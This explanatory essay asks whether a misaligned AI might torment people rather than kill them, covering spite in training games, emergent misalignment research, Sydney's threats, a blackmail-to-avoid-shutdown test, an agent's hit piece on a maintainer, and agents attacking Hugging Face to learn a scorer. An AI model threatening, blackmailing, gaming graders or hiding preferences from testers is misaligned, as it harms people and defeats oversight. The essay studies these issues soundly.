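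Greenblatt expects hostile preferences to be rarer than kind ones. People are prominent in an AI's training, so it might develop some odd preference about them, but he thinks that after reflecting on its goals it would probably care about something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't expect a concern for people picked up in training to survive such reflection either. Kindness may have one advantage, because it can follow from a general principle such as respecting the wishes of whoever already exists. The closest hostile principle is probably retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. It is common in human writing, but it would threaten people only if the AI thought they had wronged it.

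### What survivors would be for

An AI's treatment of people would depend heavily on why it spared them. People would be nearly useless as labour. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the book's online material, argues that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI capable of taking over could presumably build better workers. People would be even less useful as a source of power, which is how the machines in *The Matrix* use them, because bodies take in more energy than they give out.

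**Slight concern.** An AI with a little concern for people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, or store them as digital copies. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways such concern could go wrong, as illustrations rather than forecasts. An AI might alter people to suit its taste, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might leave digitised humans alone in a simulated world, where the first to master the environment would rule the rest until the stars died out. Several of these would involve great suffering, but the AI wouldn't be punishing anyone. The closest case is an AI that grants every human wish, including wishes for vengeance. That could produce real and lasting punishment, but the motive would come from people.

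An AI might keep humans alive for trade, but people themselves would have little to sell. Yudkowsky compares their position to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77, which would work only if he couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take us apart and make a better trading partner from the material. The AI would therefore have to trade with someone else who wanted humans preserved, such as an alien civilisation it might meet later. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states to sell to aliens. Some writers extend the idea to acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

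Under any such deal, how people were treated would depend on what the buyer wanted. A buyer who cared about people would want them to live well, and a collector might want them in storage, where they would feel nothing. Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for us as death. It's hard to see why a buyer would want people to suffer, unless they already hated humans or wanted to put pressure on someone who cared about them.

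An AI might keep people in order to study them. It might want to predict how other evolved species would behave if it met them, and we are the only technological species it could examine directly. For many purposes, copies or simulations would work as well as living people, and the AI could rerun them from the same starting point. Experiments are the most plausible reason for an indifferent AI to hurt people on purpose, because some things, such as how a person behaves under pain or threat, are hard to learn without hurting or threatening someone.

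Even so, the suffering would not be punishment, and research usually reaches a point where more subjects add little. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of subjects, so going from ten thousand subjects to a million would only cut the error to a tenth. An AI that studied people for some further purpose would stop, or switch to a method that takes fewer resources, once its predictions were good enough. An AI that had curiosity about humans as a final goal might never finish, but it could discover most facts about people without hurting them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a drive somewhat like curiosity, but they expect it to be a strange version, and there's no particular reason it would be directed at human pain.

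**Hostages.** A weak AI in the middle of a takeover could have good reasons to keep people alive. Greenblatt notes that it might need human allies for a while, and Christiano suggests that it might carry out threats to make others back down. Hostages are useful only while someone who cares about them can still concede something. On Earth, that would end at about the time the AI gained complete control, so this reason is strongest when the AI is least able to hold anyone for centuries. Captives might remain useful for bargaining with other powerful agents, if such agents exist and care about humans. Threats are the one mechanism that Greenblatt singles out as likely to produce outcomes worse than death, although he considers the whole category of active motives to kill or gravely harm people pretty unlikely.

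### The chatbot that threatened its users

The chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023 is some evidence against the narrow-target argument. Early users published conversations in which the chatbot, whose internal code name was Sydney, insulted them, accused them of wronging it and made threats, although nobody at Microsoft had wanted it to.

Pressman recalls Yudkowsky dismissing the torment scenario because we won't get close enough to aligning an AI for it to fail by feeling "anything so human as spite", and he offers Sydney as a counterexample. He says he cannot find the original statement, so the attribution rests on his memory. Yudkowsky's article on hyperexistential risk makes the weaker claim that torment is a much smaller target than death, which Sydney doesn't refute. Pressman deliberately leaves the objection undeveloped because he thinks spreading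 detailed versions of the idea is itself harmful.

The objection is a good one against the dismissal as he remembers it. A company trying to make a helpful assistant got something that at least talked like a resentful person, without anyone solving alignment first. Learning from human text was enough to make spiteful behaviour possible.

The usual reply is that hostile words don't show a stable goal. A language model can continue an angry conversation in an angry voice, just as it can write a villain's dialogue, and then be pleasant to the next user. Sydney's worst outbursts tended to come in long conversations, and Microsoft reduced them within days by limiting conversation length. Hostility that ends with the conversation is very different from the motive in the scenario, which would have to last for centuries and shape what the AI did when nobody was provoking it. Sydney's users also saw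 only its words, and nobody showed that it would give up other goals to hurt them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's humane behaviour in training is fairly weak evidence of what it will do once it is much smarter and has far more options. If they are right, cruel behaviour is fairly weak evidence too, so neither pleasant conversations with today's chatbots nor Sydney's threats can show whether a future AI will be spiteful. Better evidence would come from testing whether training can give a model a hostile preference that it pursues in new situations, even when doing so sets back its other aims.

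## Could training give an AI a wish to punish?

Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score depends only on what the model does, so different motives can score equally well if they produce the same behaviour. A dog that barks at burglars to protect the house gets the same praise as one that barks at them because it hates all strangers, and the two behave differently only when a guest arrives. Similarly, an AI could acquire a spiteful preference that nobody intended, as long as the preference led to high-scoring behaviour during training. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this might happen but do not estimate how likely any of them is.

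### Four ways to select for spite

Spite can be an advantage because of how others react to it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If everyone knows that one driver hates the other enough to accept a crash, the other will probably swerve, and the spiteful driver wins without crashing. His spite commits him to a threat that a driver who cared only about his own safety would abandon. Training that set AIs against each other in games like this could favour spiteful ones, even if they rarely had to act on their spite.

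But in theoretical work by Dekel and others (2007), cited by Macé and colleagues, selection doesn't favour spiteful preferences if the other players can't observe them. If other drivers can't see a driver's hatred, it doesn't frighten them and only makes him crash more often.

An AI can also win contests directly through spite. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each start with 10 points, and a developer copies whichever finishes with more points. A can work, which adds 3 points to its own score, or sabotage B in one of two ways.

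| A's move | Score (A–B) if B does nothing | Score (A–B) if B works |
|---|---|---|
| Work: gain 3 points | 13–10, A wins | 13–13, tie |
| Sabotage: take 3 points off B | 10–7, A wins | 10–10, tie |
| Costly sabotage: pay 1 point to take 5 off B | 9–5, A wins | 9–8, A wins |

A is as likely to win by taking 3 points from B as by gaining 3 points. Costly sabotage does better than either, although it leaves A with fewer points than it started with. If the developer instead chose which AIs to copy by each AI's own score, working would be A's best move.

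This pressure weakens as the number of contestants grows. Suppose ten AIs have 10 points each. One that earns points by working moves ahead of all nine rivals, but one that takes 3 points off a single rival still ties with the other eight. Two-player contests are therefore the most worrying case. Even there, an AI can learn to win without learning spite. A chess program, for example, trains only on two-player contests, but it can choose good moves without representing what its opponent wants. Macé and colleagues say they might give up this line of work if networks never learned motives based on other agents' preferences, even after long training in games with several players.

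Training language models to compete can make them behave worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win sales, votes and social media engagement in simulations. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. But deceiving an audience to win it over is different from wanting a rival to suffer, so the result supports a general worry about competitive training more than the claim that it makes models spiteful.

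Language models also start by imitating human writing, and people often retaliate even when it does them no good. An AI that learned to copy this behaviour might also acquire a preference for retaliation. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to hurt others is rare in humans, while hatred of outgroups is more common and the wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. Imitation is therefore more likely to produce a vengeful AI than one that is spiteful towards everyone.

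An AI that copied people's wish to punish might also copy some of their restraint. According to a summary quoted by Macé and colleagues, Carlsmith and Darley (2008) found that people setting a punishment pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it deters future harm. An AI with that attitude would stop punishing once it judged that the punishment matched the offence.

Finally, an AI could learn a lesson in one setting and apply it too widely. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with grim trigger, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates until the other player cheats once, then punishes for the rest of the game. Suppose each player earns 3 points per round when both cooperate and 1 point when both refuse, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5. Cheating then gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in each round of punishment that follows,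 so two rounds of punishment are enough to leave the cheater worse off.

Suppose an AI trains with partners who have all learned not to cheat. An AI that would punish cheating for two rounds scores 300 points over 100 rounds. AIs that would punish it forever, or do something far worse, score the same because nobody cheats. Training therefore can't favour the mild AI over the harsh ones. The first time someone cheats after training, or seems to, the AI could respond in a way that nobody has ever seen or corrected.

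The example works only if cheating is extremely rare in training. If each player makes the wrong move by accident 1% of the time, only about 13% of 100-round games will pass without an accident (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Harsh punishers would lose many points, and training would favour more forgiving players. If accidents happen once in 100,000 moves, 99.8% of games will have none and the harshness will usually survive. Since AI training often involves trying out random moves, developers would probably notice harsh responses to common offences. They could more easily miss a harsh response to something that almost never comes up, such as an attempt to shut the AI down for good.

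An AI could also learn a harsh strategy without wishing to see anyone suffer. Macé and colleagues suggest two ways the strategy might turn into such a wish. It might be simpler for a network to learn a dislike of cheats than to work out each time whether punishing them will be useful. Or an AI might pick up many small motives early in training, which later "crystallize" into a coherent goal. On a different view, the path training takes hardly matters, and the outcome depends only on what the training rewards and which solutions networks tend to find. Researchers don't yet know which view is right, so they can't predict whether a spiteful tendency that appeared early would be part of the finished AI's goals.

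### Hostility that nobody trained for

Researchers discovered by accident that training can unintentionally make a model hostile. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT. Fine-tuning gives a finished model a short extra round of training on a narrow task. They used 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw that the text didn't mention.

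According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

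When the team asked for philosophical thoughts, the model replied that "Humans should be enslaved by AI". When they asked for a wish, it replied "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that, when asked about inspiring AIs from science fiction, the models named systems such as Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. These answers are hostile, but they are about ruling or killing people, not keeping them alive to suffer. The stated reason for killing was also practical, the model's own safety, and an AI that really had that motive would lose it once nobody could endanger it.

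The hostility was also inconsistent. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, and the same question could get a pleasant answer one time and a malicious one the next. Later experiments produced a stronger effect. When a team trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations instead of code, the models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were also more coherent.

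Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to stand for one thing each. The tool found 2.1 million features. The team picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning, turned each one up to see what happened, and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment.

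They called the most powerful of the ten a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave well. In another experiment, the team rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers. In its written reasoning, the model then sometimes mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

A related technique compares a model's behaviour under opposite instructions. As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe it, Runjin Chen and colleagues told a model to be evil in one set of runs and kind in another. They then subtracted one average pattern of internal activity from the other:

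persona vector = average activity when told to be evil − average activity when told to be kind

Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along such vectors, which could explain emergent misalignment. But researchers build the vector for evil from a model instructed to act evil, so finding it in another model shows that the second model resembles one playing that role, which isn't enough to show that it wants to hurt anyone.

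*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four smaller models with public weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers made 17% to 35% of the models' responses misaligned. Turning up a single feature in a normal model raised the figure to as much as 62%, and turning one down in a misaligned model could reduce it to about 1%. Most of the features that caused misalignment involved seeking power and treating ethics as an obstacle. One made a model write "One world, one people, all worshipping me". The feature with the largest effect made another model propose cruel plans in the voice of a "harmful assistant", but the model sometimes added a disclaimer that the plans were hypothetical, which suggests it was playing a role.

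Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil personality. They took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and measured how closely each one resembled the fine-tuning data, as represented inside the original model. The less a question resembled the data, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer was. The correlation between a question's distance from the data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the ranking perfectly. Rewriting the fine-tuning data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut the effect by about half on average.

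They then compared fine-tuned models with models simply instructed to be evil. Distance from the data strongly predicted how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were, with an average correlation of −0.75 on a broader set of questions, but hardly predicted anything for the instructed models on average (−0.08). If fine-tuning had switched on an evil character, the two groups should have behaved alike. However, the instructed models differed widely, with a correlation of −0.66 for one and +0.69 for another, so the contrast is less clear than it first looks.

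The studies also conflict on how general the internal cause is. Li and colleagues found a pattern of activity linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed the same pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice. If both models had the same underlying fault, this should have made the second one safer, but its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the pattern they found in the medical model itself reduced the rate to 1.3%.

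The hostility in these experiments is uneven and depends heavily on context. It can also be easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless training examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including further training on good behaviour, and found that a model could pass the standard tests afterwards but become as broadly misaligned as before when a particular context triggered it. It also found that such triggers can be hard to predict. A few hundred clean answers therefore don't prove that the tendency has gone, though a hidden tendency of this kind still falls short of a lasting goal.

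### Stories about evil machines

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks fiction about evil AIs contributed to one of its models' worst results. In a 2025 test, a model read a company's emails and learned that the person about to shut it down was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude, often tried to blackmail him.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded the wrong thing by mistake, or some other part of training might have generalised badly. They think the third explanation is largely responsible: safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so it hadn't taught Claude how to behave when acting on its own with tools. In that unfamiliar setting, they argue, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what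 an AI in such a story would do. They say it most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming mainly "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Two of their results support this. In a related test, Claude misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. Training models on invented stories about AIs that behave well also reduced misbehaviour, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

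But the fact that good stories help doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Any material that showed a model how to act in such situations might have helped, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly why the stories work. Another of their remedies contained no fiction about AIs. It consisted of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and it reduced misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%.

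Vetter and colleagues tested the effect of dark stories more directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found recurring narratives about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did when the team turned it into questions and answers written by an AI. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data had only a limited effect, mostly in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

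One possible explanation is that a model learns what villains do from stories about them, but learns to answer like a villain from answers written in a villain's voice. These experiments don't show how fiction affects a model during the first and much longer stage of training, when it learns most of what it knows. The best test would be to train two otherwise identical models from the start, one with stories about evil AIs and one without, but this would be very expensive for a large model.

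The blackmail was a means of preventing a shutdown, not revenge. A typical model reasoned that a shutdown would keep it from serving its goal and that the affair gave it leverage. Hurting the man would have been useless if it didn't stop the shutdown. The scenario was also contrived for effect. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. The test shows that a model can choose to threaten someone, but it is poor evidence of how often that would happen in ordinary use, and it doesn't show that any model enjoys making threats for their own sake.

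### Paying to punish

Economic games come closer to measuring spite, because they can require a player to give up points to hurt someone. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which a model and a partner each start with 100 points. Each can give the other 50, and the recipient gets double that amount. In one version, the model gives and the partner doesn't, so the model has 50 points left and the partner has 200. The model can then remove 30 of the partner's points by giving up 6 of its own (1 for every 5), which leaves the model with 44 and the partner with 170.

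The game ends there, so the model can't earn the 6 points back by changing how the partner plays later. A player who wanted only points would therefore never give them up to punish the partner. Someone who does so might want revenge, but might also want to reduce inequality or uphold a norm. A language model could also be copying what people typically do in such games, since its training data probably includes many papers describing this.

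The results so far don't show a consistent preference for punishment. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness, which resembles human vengeance. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become free-riders in public goods games, where each player can contribute to a shared pot or keep their points and benefit from the others' contributions. Free-riding is selfish but almost the opposite of spite, because a spiteful player gives up points to make someone else worse off.

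The most troubling result comes from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). In its version of the public goods game, players could pay to punish each other after every round. Some models punished the players who had contributed most. Human players sometimes do this too, and they may be retaliating, since generous players are often the ones who punish others. Retaliation can't explain the behaviour of the models that showed this pattern most strongly, because they punished generous players in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

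The models seem more likely to have misunderstood the game, or followed some habit that the wording set off, than to have harmed cooperative players out of general spite. The pattern reversed direction between models of different sizes and changed substantially with the wording of the instructions. A real preference for hurting generous people shouldn't depend much on what the experimenter calls the penalty. Whatever the cause, a developer who put such a model in charge of real penalties would have a serious problem.

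### Agents outside the laboratory

In February 2026, an AI agent appeared to take revenge on a person. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a small code change from an account called crabby-rathbun. He rejected it because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him by name of "prejudice" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

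It isn't certain how much of this the agent did by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged AI agent" and points out that people were clearly behind some apparent AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Shambaugh, the maintainer, noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up on his blog, that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed it.

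The owner later came forward anonymously, according to a copy of a post on Longterm Wiki. They described the agent as a social experiment, said they had switched it between models from several companies, and did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the attack. If the account is true, no single model's training could have given the agent a lasting grudge. Any hostility that survived a switch would have had to come from the agent's instructions and saved text, or from a tendency the models shared.

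The post was a real attack on Shambaugh's reputation, but even if the agent acted alone, that doesn't show that the agent wanted him to suffer. It may have been trying to pressure him into accepting the code. Rejected contributors also write angry posts, so a model could produce one by continuing the story in the usual way. The post took little effort, and there is no sign that the agent gave up another goal to hurt him.

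A much more damaging incident seems to have involved less hostility. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An early report in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* said they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". On that account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to get a passing grade.

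These cases suggest that the results of an agent's actions are a poor guide to its motives. The agent that wrote an insulting blog post sounded vengeful, while the agents that broke into a company mostly seem to have been indifferent to it. METR's conclusion is limited because its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked. METR has called for more inquiries of this kind to find out what "motives" lay behind each serious incident and how training produced them.

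### How to tell a wish from a performance

A hostile sentence from an AI could have at least four explanations. It might be a one-off, since a model picks each word partly at random. The model might be playing a role that the conversation invited. It might have a habit from training that it repeats in certain circumstances, whether or not doing so achieves anything. Or it might want someone to suffer as an end in itself. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what the model would do if the conditions changed.

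| Explanation | What should happen when conditions change |
|---|---|
| One-off output | Repeating the question usually gets a harmless answer. |
| Role | The hostility disappears when the model gets a different name or character. |
| Habit | The hostility returns in familiar situations, even when it is pointless, but stops if the usual method is unavailable. |
| Terminal preference | The model looks for new ways to hurt its target and gives up other things to do it. |

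A researcher could test most of these with the game in which a model gives up 6 points to take 30 off an unfair partner. Making the model give up 30 points instead would show how much it would sacrifice. Keeping the penalty secret from the partner would remove any deterrent effect. The researcher could also let the model use the 6 points to recover the 50 it gave away. A model that wanted fair treatment would probably recover its points, whereas a vengeful one might still choose the penalty. If the researcher then removed the penalty option, a model with a real wish to punish might look for another way to harm the partner, such as warning future players not to cooperate with it.

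The hostile choices would be evidence of a terminal preference only if they recurred across different names, wordings and games. The public goods results don't meet that standard, and neither does Claude's behaviour in the sabotage test, which changed with the AI's name. Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened its users, was never tested this way.

Asking a model about its motives can help, but the answers are hard to interpret. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, so its answer did indicate a problem. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such self-descriptions change when further training realigns the model. But Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, so the wording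 of a question can affect which character replies.

Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became active before the model's answers showed any misalignment, so developers could use it as an early warning. But the feature is a sign of a persona, and nobody has identified a feature that distinguishes playing a cruel character from wanting what the character wants.

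Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from its training. An AI that understood it was being tested could also hide a preference it expected its developers to remove. A preference that survived retraining would be more convincing evidence, but the closest example so far is the hidden, context-dependent misbehaviour that *Conditional misalignment* found, which might be only a persistent habit.

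If an AI with power over people played a vengeful character, it would hurt them, perhaps terribly, whether or not it wanted anything in a deeper sense. The difference between a role and a real wish matters mainly for how long the harm would last. Most roles end when the context changes, but the role of a character who refuses to be changed might not, because an AI that played it convincingly would also resist being given another role. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, something like this happened on a small scale in the blackmail test, where a model acting out a story tried to prevent its own shutdown. That role had to last for only one short scenario, whereas the role of a punisher would have to survive centuries of copying, repairs and upgrades.

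## Could an error reverse an AI's goals?

An AI could also come to pursue human suffering because of a mistake in a well-intentioned goal. To pursue what people value, a system needs some way to rank outcomes, and a complete ranking identifies the worst outcome as well as the best.

A sign flip is an error that makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal. Suppose a system scores three possible futures: flourishing at +10, extinction at 0 and prolonged suffering at −10. A sign flip would multiply every score by −1.

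| Outcome | Full scale | Full scale, reversed | "Dead or worse" shares one label | Shared label, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prolonged suffering | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |

If an AI ranks outcomes on a full scale with prolonged suffering at the bottom, reversing the scale puts prolonged suffering at the top. If extinction and suffering share one label, the reversed system ranks them equally. It would then probably kill people, because that usually takes less effort than keeping them alive.

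The shared label has a drawback even without an error, because the system also has no reason to prefer a quick death to prolonged suffering. That would be a serious flaw if the AI ever had to choose between the two.

### The reversed reward of 2019

OpenAI once made this kind of mistake with a real but harmless system. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

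A model that chases such a reward without limits ends up writing strings of repeated words that happen to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary text:

total = reward − β × drift

Drift is the logarithm of how many times more likely a passage is under the new model than under the original, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Their account is brief. The likeliest reading is that reversing the whole total would have rewarded drift, and that the second flip turned the penalty the right way round again:

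- Whole total reversed: −reward + β × drift, which favours text that is unpleasant and incoherent.
- What the model apparently learned from: −reward − β × drift, which favours text that is unpleasant and fluent.

The team had told the people comparing passages to judge sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text very harshly. The reversed model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocuous the opening was. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have let anyone rating the text halt the run.

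The output that Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad" was bad by the standard of those ratings, which covered only the style of short passages. A sign flip can steer a system only towards the worst outcome that its scores distinguish. Explicit and offensive text also fell under the same instruction, yet the model settled on explicit text alone. This suggests that although a shared label removes the incentive to favour the worse of two outcomes, it doesn't guarantee that a reversed system will produce the milder one.

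### Could it happen with present methods?

Current training methods don't rule out the same bug. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), developers still commonly add a drift penalty to the reward, partly to keep the text fluent. The penalty would also keep a model fluent if its reward were reversed.

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, and only afterwards learns which answers its developers prefer. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) tested a model after only the first stage. The model favoured the option in line with the developers' values in 10 of 20 decision scenarios, and later training created the preference for that option. This is a small test of one such model, but it suggests that an error in the later stage could reverse a model's preferences while leaving its knowledge intact.

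West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, so a model that distinguishes them better may be easier to turn toward the bad. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers some support. In its experiments, models trained on more examples of good behaviour performed better at first, but got worse faster after a little training in the opposite direction. The paper attributes this to a tendency of models to return to what they learned in the first stage of training, which is different from adopting the opposite of good values.

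Even a complete reversal today would differ greatly from the example with three futures. People rate a chatbot's answers to requests, not every possible future of the world, and those ratings presumably contain little information about whether extinction is better than endless suffering. A model trained on reversed ratings would learn to write the answers that raters like least. The experiments with insecure code showed that such training can also make a model hostile in other contexts, but not consistently, and nobody has shown that it produces a lasting wish to make people suffer.

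### Keeping the design far from the worst outcome

In his article on hyperexistential risk, Yudkowsky proposes that developers design any advanced AI so that no single simple mistake could turn it into one whose outcome would be worse than death. An AI that maximises a complete and correct account of human values fails this test, because one sign flip would make it minimise those values.

We accept that a single error could reverse the output of other machines. A calculator could return −34 instead of 34 for 17 + 17, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky thinks developers can do little more than this to prevent extinction. But he wants them to keep AI designs far from any that would lead to outcomes worse than death, which he considers feasible because those outcomes are such a small share of the possibilities.

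He considers protecting the AI with a decoy, something harmless that developers would make it score as far worse than anything that could happen to people. His example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If prolonged suffering scores −10 and the paper scores −1,000, a sign flip would change those scores to +10 and +1,000. The AI would then cover everything with copies of the paper, killing everyone rather than keeping them alive to suffer.

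Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail because the AI would remove it before anything went wrong. A correctly working AI would try to keep the paper from ever existing. Nobody would write that code by chance, so the paper could come about only because of the decoy, through a sign flip or through someone using it as a threat. The AI would therefore best serve its own goals by building a successor that doesn't care about the paper. Without the decoy, the successor's worst outcome would be prolonged suffering.

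A possible repair is to make the AI dislike an event that people don't care about but that would happen now and then anyway. The AI would have a reason to keep the dislike, because deleting it wouldn't stop the event. The developers would have to set the dislike's strength carefully, or the AI would neglect everything else to prevent the event. Even then, the decoy works only if the error reverses the whole score. If the error reverses only the part about people, suffering rises to +10 while the paper stays at −1,000, so the AI seeks suffering and avoids the paper.

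A neater safeguard is designed to work whether the AI maximises or minimises its goal. Let U run from 0 for the worst future to 1 for the best, and let X be a trivial switch that the AI can set to +1 or −1. Developers tell the AI to maximise X × U, so it sets X to +1 and aims for U = 1. If a sign flip makes it minimise X × U instead, it sets X to −1 and still aims for U = 1. Like the other devices, this protects only against errors its designer thought of. If an error replaces U with 1 − U before U is multiplied by X, the AI treats the worst future as the best.

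Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early advanced AI a complete account of human values, especially of the things people dislike more than death. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid affecting the world in ways its operators hadn't approved. Flipping a sign in such a system could still kill everyone, but wouldn't make it pursue anything worse. He allows that an AI might learn from examples labelled by people, if they gave the same label to everything "dead or worse". *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) similarly argues for concentrating on the worst outcomes, since avoiding a set of bad outcomes is easier than achieving one highly specific good one.

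### Can a language model do without this information?

Developers can no longer apply the strict version of Yudkowsky's remedy to models trained on vast amounts of human text, because that text includes descriptions of hell, memoirs of captivity and arguments about which fates are worse than death. They could filter out some of it, but people's fears appear throughout history, medicine, law and fiction. A model without knowledge of them would be much less useful and might hurt people without recognising that it was doing so.

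A weaker safeguard is still possible, because a model can learn what people dread without having a goal that refers to it. In training, developers could give all the worst outcomes the same label instead of teaching the model to rank them. It's hard to say how much this would help, because a model that already has the concept of suffering might need only a small change to pursue causing it.

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes building AIs with no values of their own. In his introduction to an interview with Harms, Wiblin describes an AI that would defer entirely to its human operators. It would have no views about how the world ought to be, accept changes willingly and be indifferent to being shut down. Reversing that goal might produce an AI that defied its operators, which would be very dangerous, but the AI wouldn't specifically aim to cause suffering.

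Wilbin says no AI company is working on this strategy. Most of the field tries to give AIs good values, as Anthropic did with Claude, which reduced misbehaviour in its tests. If Yudkowsky is right, though, a fuller account of human values also brings a system closer to the one error that would make it dreadful. Companies understandably choose detailed values, because they have measured results in favour of them, while the case against them is a theoretical argument about a rare accident.

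### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to human values but differ in a way that makes the outcome very bad. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, argues that some near misses could cause much more suffering than an AI with goals unrelated to people. An AI with nearly human values may create enormous numbers of minds and get something important wrong, while an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create minds.

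He gives an everyday example from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The campaign's chairman, John Podesta, received a fake security warning that appeared to come from Google, and an aide asked the campaign's computer staff whether it was real. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email" and recommended changing the password immediately. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The two missing letters let the hackers in, while a correct answer or complete gibberish would have done no harm.

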